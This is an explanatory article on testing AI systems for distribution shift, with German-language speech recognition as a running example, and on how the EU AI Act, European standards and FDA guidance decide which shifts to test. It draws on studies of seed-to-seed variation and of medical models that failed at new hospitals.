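# Required stress tests of AI systems under distribution shift, and how realistic shifts are chosen

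## What is a distribution shift, and what does a stress test for one measure?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers build and test an AI system and the data that the system meets in use. This difference alone can make a system perform much worse in use than in testing. Testers use a stress test to estimate the drop beforehand, by measuring performance on data deliberately made or chosen to differ from the ordinary test data. Regulators increasingly ask developers to show that performance holds when the data change, but they rarely say which changes to test, and how informative a stress test is depends on that choice.

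Suppose a company trains a speech recogniser on recordings of German as people speak it in Germany, then sells it in Austria. The written language is nearly the same in both countries, but pronunciation and some of the vocabulary differ. *Graz Language Database Improves Automatic Speech Recognition of Austrian German* (Schoklitsch, 2024) reports that speech recognisers often fail on regional accents and word choice. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar case across the border in Bavaria. It tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used recogniser, on children's stories from a public broadcaster. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words as a share of the words in the correct transcript, was 9% for stories in Standard German and 31% for stories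 in dialect. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the scoring compared dialect speech with a Standard German transcript and so counted some acceptable renderings of dialect grammar as errors.

Speaking style may matter more than nationality or dialect. Linke, Wepner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Kaldi for Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Austrian German*, recorded Austrian speakers both reading sentences aloud and chatting for an hour with someone they knew well. Their best word error rates were 0.4% on the read speech and 48.5% on the conversations. The acoustic training data included Austrian speech in both cases, so a mismatch between countries can't account for the gap. The 0.4% overstates how well the recogniser handles read speech, because the speakers read mostly the same sentences and the researchers had built the language model from those texts. If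 a company checked its recogniser on Austrians reading aloud and then sold it for transcribing phone calls, its test would have covered the shift in dialect but missed a large shift in speaking style.

### The kinds of shift

Write x for an input, such as a recording, and y for the correct answer, such as its transcript. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and answer. It factors in two ways:

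P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The left-hand factoring multiplies P(x), the mix of inputs, by P(y | x), the distribution of correct answers for a given input. The right-hand factoring multiplies P(y), the frequency of each outcome, by P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for a given outcome. Researchers name shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. If customers start calling from cars instead of quiet rooms, the speech recogniser receives noisier recordings, but the correct transcript of any given recording does not change.

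In **label shift**, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. The usual example is flu season, when more patients have flu but flu causes the same symptoms as before. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. When 2% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. When 20% have flu, that probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. Because P(y | x) changes in this way, a model trained on summer data will underestimate how likely a patient with a fever is to have flu in winter.

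In **concept shift**, the relation between input and correct answer changes, and not only because some outcomes have become more or less common. For example, *Sessel* usually means an armchair in Germany but an ordinary chair in Austria, so a system that translates the word correctly in Berlin mistranslates it in Vienna. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example with higher stakes, in which a classifier learns how postcode relates to reoffending from defendants in one Florida county, but the relation is reversed in an Idaho county.

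A **subpopulation shift** changes the proportion of data that comes from each group, while the same groups remain present. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats the data as a mixture of domains such as regions or hospitals. Each domain d has a distribution P_d and a weight q_d, so the overall distribution P is the sum of q_d P_d over all domains, and a subpopulation shift changes the weights. One WILDS model, which classifies land use from satellite images, was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, so its average accuracy depends heavily on how many images from each region the test set contains.

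These categories overlap. If the correct answer for a given input is the same in every group, a change in the group mix is just a covariate shift. If it differs between groups, the pooled P(y | x) changes with the mix even though nothing has changed inside any group, which looks like concept shift to someone without group labels. Real shifts also often combine categories. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that during an epidemic the frequency of a disease may change while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter its symptoms, which breaks the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift. They also call those assumptions unverifiable. The category names are more useful for stating what a test holds fixed than for diagnosing what has changed in deployment.

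### Why the ordinary test does not show the problem

Developers normally set aside part of their data at random, train on the rest, and measure performance on the part they set aside. Because the split is random, the two parts resemble each other, including in their mix of groups. Lopez-Paz and colleagues call this in-domain evaluation and distinguish it from out-domain evaluation, which uses examples from a different distribution. Draft technical standards make the same distinction.

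Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on group A and 80% on group B. If the data are 90% A and 10% B, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5%. If it is used where the groups are equally common, the average is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5%. The performance drop, meaning performance under ordinary conditions minus performance under the shift on the same metric, is 6 percentage points, even though neither the model nor its accuracy on each group has changed. When only the mix of two groups changes, the drop equals the decrease in A's share times the accuracy gap between the groups, here 0.4 × 15.

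A bigger held-out set would not have helped, since it would only have estimated the 93.5% more precisely. Nor can that figure tell apart models that will fare very differently after the shift:

| Invented model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average at 90/10 | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 3 | 96% | 71% | 93.5% | 83.5% |

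A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting results for each group separately, but this requires group labels and enough test cases from the small group. In a test set of 1,000 cases, only 100 come from group B, so the estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Reweighting the results cannot help with a group or condition that is absent from the held-out data.

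### Underspecification

Real training procedures also produce models that score equally well on the ordinary test but perform differently on other data. The standard source is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a preprint that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) later published in revised form under the same title. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They treat this as a separate cause of failure from a structural mismatch between training data and use, because even when the pipeline can produce a model that would cope with the shift, nothing in it selects that model over the others.

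Their main experiment used fifty image classifiers of the same standard design, ResNet-50, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They performed almost identically on the ordinary ImageNet test, at 75.9% accuracy with a spread of 0.11 points. The researchers then tested them on corrupted copies of the test images. On heavily pixelated images, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation across the fifty models was 2.4 points, about twenty times the spread on clean images.

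The shift lowered the mean by 56 points, and all fifty models lost most of that amount. The wider spread means that the size of the drop depends partly on which of the fifty apparently identical models a developer ships. A stress test result therefore applies to one trained model, and a developer who retrains with a new seed can't simply reuse the old result. The result also doesn't carry over readily to other shifts. D'Amour and Heller (2021) note in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for a wider audience, that a model's standing on one corruption may be a poor guide to its standing on another.

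Pixelation is a synthetic shift, but the team found the same pattern in a case closer to clinical practice. They trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the seed, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Accuracy on the new camera varied more between models than the ordinary test would suggest. In a similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions, accuracy for particular skin types varied across seeds even though overall accuracy was stable.

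Later work has mostly supported this. In the September 2026 preprint *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy adapted a speech model with two billion parameters to English audiobook recordings six times, changing only the random seed. The six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the audiobooks did worst. Every run started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and the random switching-off of connections during training, and one would expect that to make the runs more alike. Three runs of a model four times the size differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. More training data, and more varied data, reduced the seed's influence on the error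 gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it. The study covers only English and one family of models.

Seed-to-seed variation also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulation to add this variation to the statistics of medical imaging comparisons, and concluded that claiming one model beats another takes more evidence than the usual calculation requires.

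Some evidence points the other way for large language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next token (a word or word fragment). Larger models' predictions diverged early in training and then became more similar again, while smaller models' predictions never did. If the same pattern holds for performance under shift, larger models might differ less from seed to seed. But the study did not measure performance under shift, and it found the weakest agreement on infrequent tokens, which a shift is liable to make more common.

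### Stress tests, adversarial tests and monitoring

The 2020 preprint sorts stress tests by what they compare. A stratified test reports performance separately for groups such as skin types. A shifted test reports average performance on a different distribution, such as pixelated images or images from a new camera. A contrastive test alters one feature of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and records whether the output changes when it should not. In each case the tester chooses a set of examples or alterations, measures how the model performs on them, and can run the same set on another model for comparison.

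In adversarial testing, by contrast, an opponent picks the input to make the model fail, usually after studying its responses. A successful attack shows that a damaging input exists and that someone with a certain amount of effort or access can find it. It gives little information about how often users would encounter such an input by chance. The two kinds of test can overlap, since one can also choose a whole distribution against a particular model, as the preprint does in a theoretical section. But a shift chosen to hurt one model is a poor basis for comparing it with others, and a high score on noisy phone calls is no evidence that a recogniser will withstand noise crafted to fool it.

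Monitoring happens after release, on the data the model receives in use. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that tracks the error rate directly. Before release, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the model's error and sets a tolerance. As correct answers come in, perhaps with a delay, the operator updates a lower confidence bound on the error in use. An alarm goes off when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from before release plus the tolerance. The bounds stay valid under continuous checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance, however long the monitor runs. Unlike a stress test, monitoring catches shifts that no one thought to test, but some users have already had worse service by the time the alarm goes off.

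The tolerance exists because many shifts do no harm. In the example of groups A and B, error before release is 6.5%. With a tolerance of 3 points, a move from a 90/10 mix to 80/20 raises error to 8% and should pass without an alarm, whereas a move to 50/50 raises it to 12.5% and should eventually trigger one. A move towards more of group A would improve the average, and no change of mix affects model 2 in the table. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a harmless label shift in which one class falls from 70% of the data to 30%, but the two classes lie far enough apart that a model which separates them well before the shift still does so afterwards. Koh and colleagues list several shifts in real data that they left out of their benchmark because performance did not drop appreciably, including recognising objects from a car in different locations and judging the sentiment of reviews by different users.

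A detector that only compares new inputs with old ones would flag many of these cases, and each alarm might lead to a needless review or retraining. It would also miss a pure concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. The operator needs correct answers for at least some of the new cases to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. For a speech recogniser, that means paying someone in Austria to transcribe calls.

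## What does the EU AI Act require, and what does it leave open?

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the party that develops it and places it on the market, to make the system robust and test it before sale. The Act doesn't list the shifts to test or set a pass mark, which would be either the largest allowed drop in performance or the lowest allowed performance under shift. It leaves these details to technical standards and, where those are late or too general, to the provider.

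*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the Act. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. The second is to serve a purpose in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

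Suppose the company with the German speech recogniser builds it into software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the candidates. Recruitment falls under Annex III, so the company now has to meet the Act's requirements to sell the software in Austria.

### The provisions that bear on shift

Article 15 is the central provision. Its first paragraph requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

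The article does not use the term "distribution shift", so whether paragraph 4 covers it is open to interpretation. A Viennese accent is not an error or a fault, and calling it an inconsistency is a stretch. Nolte and colleagues nevertheless equate the Act's robustness with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which includes maintaining performance when the data change. Their reading seems right. A recital, which is a non-binding explanatory passage before the articles, adds "unexpected situations" to the list of things a system should withstand. Even if paragraph 4 did not cover a large decline in performance, paragraph 1 probably would.

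Paragraph 4 expressly addresses one cause of shift. If a system keeps learning after sale, its outputs can affect the data it later learns from, as when hiring software retrains on the careers of the people it recommended. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back in this way. A model that no longer learns can also change the data it receives, for instance if candidates start to imitate a style of speech that scores highly. Nolte and colleagues think providers may have to address that too, under the general duty in paragraph 1.

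Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test their systems. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and evaluate the risks that could arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must then test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The article does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the term could naturally be read as a limit with a stated level of confidence, such as a word error rate below 15% with 95% confidence.

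A provider that has to fix its threshold in advance can't choose one to fit the results, but it still chooses both the threshold and the test data. Say the company tests its recogniser on 900 German interviews and 100 Austrian ones of equal length, and finds word error rates of 8% and 30%. The average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 10.2%, which meets the 15% threshold, but the software would fail on the Austrian interviews alone. It is doubtful that the company may rely only on the average, since anyone who sells such software in Austria can foresee Austrian accents. The duty to identify foreseeable risks therefore limits the choice of shifts to some extent, even without a list of required shifts.

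*Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take into account, as far as the intended purpose requires, the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. For the interview software, the geographical setting would include Austria, the contextual setting might be a video call with a cheap microphone, and the behavioural setting would be people talking freely instead of reading aloud. The functional setting might be whether the software screens a thousand applicants or ranks five finalists.

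These four adjectives are the closest the Act comes to a list of shifts, but the Act requires the provider to make its data resemble the place of use, which removes a difference that a stress test would measure. If the company collects enough Austrian interviews, it can satisfy Article 10 without finding out how well the recogniser works with a dialect or microphone missing from its data. A provider may also meet the requirement with a combination of data sets, so no single set has to be representative.

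Testing for subpopulation shift requires group labels, but some of the relevant traits, such as ethnicity and health, are special categories of personal data, which EU law protects more strictly. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. This would probably let providers compare error rates between ethnic groups, but it does not give them general permission to collect group labels for robustness tests.

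The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority, instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. If the company has measured a 30% word error rate on Austrian interviews, it has to disclose that accent affects performance. If it never ran the test, it has less to disclose, and the dispute is then over whether it should have foreseen the problem. That is easy to argue for accents, but it would be harder for, say, a new audio compression format that a video-call service introduces a year later.

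Article 72, on monitoring after sale, covers problems of that kind. According to the law firm CMS, it requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must follow a written plan. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to evaluate any further risks that the monitoring data reveal. Article 72 does not specify how often the provider must check the system, how large a decline must trigger action, or how the provider is to obtain the correct answers needed for monitoring.

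In all these provisions, the extent of the duty depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. A company could narrow the conditions it must answer for by describing its product as suitable only for interviews in Standard German, recorded indoors with a headset. The rule on foreseeable misuse limits this tactic, since recruiters in Graz will predictably use the product to interview speakers of the local dialect over a laptop microphone. It is unsettled how far that limit extends.

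### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of product law (Annex I). The first group would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026. Monitoring under Article 72 is also delayed in practice, although the postponement does not name that article, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same two dates. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

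Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A distribution shift does not end this exemption, because it can ruin a system's performance without changing its design. If the company sells its interview software in 2027 before the December deadline and never redesigns it, a later change in who applies for jobs will not bring it under Article 15. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

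The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 9 to 15, which already excluded cars and aircraft. Lawmakers are to incorporate the requirements for these products into each sector's own rules. The articles do apply to medical devices and most other Annex I products, but the Commission may limit them where product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

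### How standards are to fill the gap

EU product law commonly states a general requirement and leaves the technical content to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, gives products that follow it a presumption of conformity with the law. Providers may prove compliance in some other way, but following the standard is safer. If a harmonised standard listed distribution shifts and set pass marks for job-interview software, those would in practice become the test.

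In its standardisation request M/593, the Commission asked for standards for the AI Act, including standards on robustness. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, accepted the request in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the Commission asked that the standards address risks common to AI systems in general and, where relevant, include specifications for particular domains and uses. It also asked for concrete, verifiable requirements, including testing procedures. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how a provider should choose among them.

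The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, leaned more towards generality. Tamponi and colleagues report that it wanted a few horizontal requirements, which apply across all sectors, and sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. It also expected the horizontal requirements to be prescriptive and clear enough to guide providers to suitable tests. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination hardly feasible. That may be too pessimistic, since a standard can prescribe a procedure in detail without prescribing its outcome. For example, a standard could hardly set one word error rate for every speech recogniser, but it could require every provider to list the conditions of use, collect data from each, and justify any condition left out.

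The standards bodies missed the deadline, and the 2026 amendment gives the delay as one reason why complying with the Act has been more burdensome than expected. The robustness standard is among the least advanced. Two parts of a planned European standard, EN 18229, cover the subject, and the German standards institute, DIN, lists both. One DIN entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework* is for Part 2, "Accuracy and robustness", a project that began in September 2025. In November 2026 its draft, prEN 18229-2, still had that title and a date of January 2027. The abstract beside it describes a document about transparency, presumably left over from another part of the series.

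The other entry is for Part 5, titled "Robustness". DIN gives its starting date as 4 August 2026 and, later that month, listed no draft. The committee seems to be giving robustness its own part, although it is unclear from the entries how much of the subject will remain in Part 2. A draft of Part 5 by December 2026 would be surprising. Part 2 took about sixteen months from its start to the date on its draft, and at that pace a draft of Part 5 would appear around December 2027, the month in which the first duties begin. The committee could go faster if it reuses text from Part 2. Any draft must still go through comments, a vote and the Commission's assessment before it can give a presumption of conformity.

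The delay directly affects some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's amended text, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness. Systems that meet certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now count as compliant with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but there is no similar shortcut for robustness.

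Other documents will fill part of the gap. The Commission is to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, though the amended text sets no date for them. CEN and CENELEC have also adopted ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report that classifies methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks as statistical, formal or empirical. Tamponi and colleagues find the report highly generic. A planned third part of the series is to cover tests for distribution shift.

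### Is the Act too vague?

Nolte and colleagues published the fullest legal criticism of Article 15 in February 2025, and their objections still apply because the 2026 amendment left the article unchanged. They first consider how much robustness it requires. "Appropriate" in paragraph 1 suggests a level that is good enough for the purpose, while "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 suggests the highest achievable level. They treat paragraph 4 as the more specific rule, so that for robustness "appropriate" means as resilient as possible. They then soften this considerably, because other articles require the provider to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against one another, and keep the remaining risk acceptable. A provider still doesn't know from this whether a drop of 6 points or 20 is too large.

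They also notice that the wording is stricter for robustness, where a system must be "as resilient as possible", than for cybersecurity, where it need only be "resilient". They attribute the difference to providers having more control over accidental failures, which lie mostly within their control, than over attacks, which do not. This makes sense for software bugs but fits distribution shift poorly, because a provider can control how thoroughly it prepares for the flu season or the way people in Graz speak, but not the flu season or the speech itself.

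The meaning of "consistent" is equally unclear. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure variability by the variance of a metric over time, so low variance could count as consistent performance. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that how much is tolerable depends on the context. Their suggested measure would miss differences between places. A recogniser that gets 8% of words wrong in Berlin and 30% in Vienna every month has no variance over time in either city. To catch this, a regulator would also have to require consistency across places and groups, and the article does not specify which. The word "lifecycle" is also unclear, because the Act elsewhere refers to a system's "lifetime" and defines neither term.

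The choice of metric worries them too. Article 15 leaves it to the provider, and a system can look robust on one metric and fragile on another. Take an invented screening tool that a company tests on 1,000 patients at the hospital where it was developed and on 1,000 at a new one, with 50 ill patients in each group:

| Hospital | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy | Share of ill patients found |
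|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 90% | 90% |
| New | 30 of 50 | 870 of 950 | 90% | 60% |

The share of ill patients the tool finds drops by 30 percentage points, but its accuracy doesn't change. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", which means deliberately choosing a flattering metric. Article 9 offers some protection because the provider must define its metrics beforehand and they must suit the tool's purpose. Accuracy alone doesn't suit a tool for finding ill people. But an experienced provider can often guess in advance which metric will look best.

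Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates systems, whereas most robustness research tests single models. They conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. In the interview software, transcription errors might hardly affect the scores if the scoring model uses only a few keywords, or might distort them badly if it penalises hesitant phrasing. The company could not tell which is the case from the recogniser's word error rate, so it would also need to run the whole system on Austrian interviews.

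Tamponi and colleagues, writing in November 2025, direct their criticism mainly at the standards. They argue that assessing robustness requires specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes in the input the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). Because the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model, they conclude that horizontal standards alone will be too general to guide anyone. They propose adding domain-specific standards and a shared repository of recommended tests.

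Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of medical image classifiers that use the same broad type of neural network. One team trained a classifier to detect kidney cancer in tissue images and tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other X-rays from Shenzhen and on a set from the United States. Tamponi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that even similar systems need very different robustness tests.

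The comparison shows only that two teams chose different tests, not that their systems needed different ones. The kidney-cancer team also trained on one collection of images and tested on another, from Aachen, so it could have studied distribution shift too, and an X-ray classifier could also be attacked. In the X-ray study, the Shenzhen images came from confirmed tuberculosis cases, whereas the American set had labels for features associated with the disease and also contained other lung abnormalities. A drop in performance between the two could come from the change of population or from the change in what counts as a positive case. If a standard required only testing on data from another country, a provider could comply by running this test and still not be able to interpret the result.

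Defenders of the Act's generality can reply that a law covering toys, exam marking and border control has to let the tests depend on context. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a paper on the Act's accuracy and transparency rules from the Brussels think tank CERRE, comes close to this position. It argues that techniques and uses vary so widely that useful general criteria are inherently difficult to derive. CERRE proposes setting shared elements and principles at the general level to keep practice consistent across sectors. A list of shifts in the Act itself would also become outdated. Nolte and colleagues concede that even standards, which are easier to revise than a law, can have difficulty keeping up with the technology.

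The reply is a convincing defence of Article 15, and few of the critics' demands conflict with it, since they mostly want the detail in standards and guidelines. It is a much weaker defence of standards as general as the Act. The Commission's request allows for specifications by domain, and one for recruitment software could name accents, microphones and speaking styles without burdening the makers of X-ray classifiers.

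## How do rules for medical devices and automated vehicles decide which conditions to test?

Regulators of medical devices and automated vehicles give more detail than the AI Act about which conditions a test should cover. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks device makers to test on data that represent the patients, clinics and equipment expected in actual use. Vehicle regulators ask the manufacturer to declare where its vehicle will drive itself, and then to work out which traffic situations can arise there.

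### Patients, sites and equipment

The most detailed American text for medical AI is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what companies should submit before they sell such a device. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a top priority for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, after it was on a lower-priority list the year before. Two major trade associations object that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, according to McCarty (2025) in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

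For a medical device, the conditions to test follow from the intended use, which the manufacturer describes in its submission. The FDA recommends that the test data represent the intended patients in disease severity and subtype, other illnesses, age, sex, race, ethnicity, height and weight. The data should also represent the equipment, the imaging protocol and the circumstances of measurement, including whether the patient is walking or resting. For example, if a company sells a heart monitor for everyday wear but tests it only on patients lying in hospital beds, it has left out movement, which everyday wear involves.

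Test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. The agency generally considers a single test site inadequate. It gives "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" or health systems as an example of what may be appropriate, but this is not a legal minimum. The sites should also be of different kinds, such as a community hospital and a large academic one. A company that tests on foreign patients should explain how those patients and local medical practice compare with those in the United States.

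Manufacturers should then report results by subgroup, including by site and by equipment such as camera brand. A subgroup need not be large enough for a statistically reliable result unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Results from a small subgroup can hide a serious failure. If only eight ill patients were scanned on one brand of machine and the device detected seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects runs from about 47% to nearly 100%.

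The passage closest to a stress-test requirement recommends assessing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. The agency doesn't list those changes, but it does list causes of declining performance that a company might monitor after sale, such as changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour. A company could reasonably start its list of test shifts with these causes.

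A company can also remove difficult conditions from a test unintentionally. Many devices have a quality filter that rejects poor images, and some of the rejected images may be good pictures of hard cases. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical phone apps for detecting skin disease. The numbers here are added for illustration. If each app receives 1,000 photographs, App A might reject 200 and get 760 of the remaining 800 right, or 95%, while App B rejects 50 and gets 855 of the remaining 950 right, or 90%. The FDA suggests a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected image as an error, which lowers A to 76% and B to 85.5%, reversing their ranking.

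Good Machine Learning Practice is a set of ten short principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. They call for representative data, independent training and test sets, and testing under clinically relevant conditions. Much of the draft guidance comes from these principles, but they are too general to determine which shifts to test.

The other is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency issued it in final form in December 2024 and, as the National Law Review reports, again in August 2025. Such a plan lets a manufacturer get permission in advance for specified changes to its software. It describes the changes, the protocol for making and testing them, and their likely effects. For example, the maker of a retinal scanner could foresee that clinics will buy a new type of camera, and commit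 to collecting images from it, retraining the model and releasing it only if it reaches a stated sensitivity. The plan thus sets a test and a pass mark, but only for shifts that the manufacturer foresees.

All this affects only products the FDA reviews, and that group may be shrinking. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that changes in January 2026 probably let more AI for clinical decisions reach the market without review. The agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software that same week, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

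### What happens when a test misses the shift

Two older studies show why regulators care about separate sites. Developers would build the models differently today, but the problems the studies found were largely in the data.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had developed the model on data from three health systems. The researchers calculated what it would have done in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

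At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. It also missed 67% of sepsis cases. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen sepsis case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without sepsis, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation.

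Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so part of the gap may come from a change in what counted as a correct answer rather than from the change of hospital, as with the tuberculosis X-rays from Shenzhen and the United States. The cause made little difference to a doctor in Michigan, but it matters a good deal to a regulator, because adding more hospitals to a test will not correct an unsuitable definition of the disease.

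Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) isolated a cause more convincingly in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of NIH images and 1.0% of Indiana images. They trained neural networks on one or two of the collections, then tested them on held-out images from the same source and on images from elsewhere. The models performed significantly worse on images from elsewhere in three of five comparisons.

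The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly, partly from the markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, recognising the hospital was nearly as useful as recognising the disease.

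In the combined data, knowing only which hospital an image came from is enough to predict pneumonia fairly well. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, against about 20.1% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one therefore has an AUC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this rule on their test images. Adding a second hospital to the training and test data had made the network look better on the ordinary test, because it could exploit the difference between the two hospitals. This became clear only when the network was tested on images from a third hospital, which it had never seen. The result strongly supports the FDA's advice to take test data from different sites than the development data, and it shows that having several sites isn't enough if the same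 ones supply both.

In more recent studies, some systems have done well at many sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at twelve German screening sites. Radiologists could choose whether to read each woman's images with AI support. With AI support, they found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further examination.

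The study measured how radiologists performed with the software, which is what the FDA wants to know for many devices. It was not randomised, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The twelve sites belonged to one national programme with common rules for equipment and image quality. That uniformity probably helped, so a hospital outside such a programme can't assume the same benefit.

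### Should every hospital run its own test?

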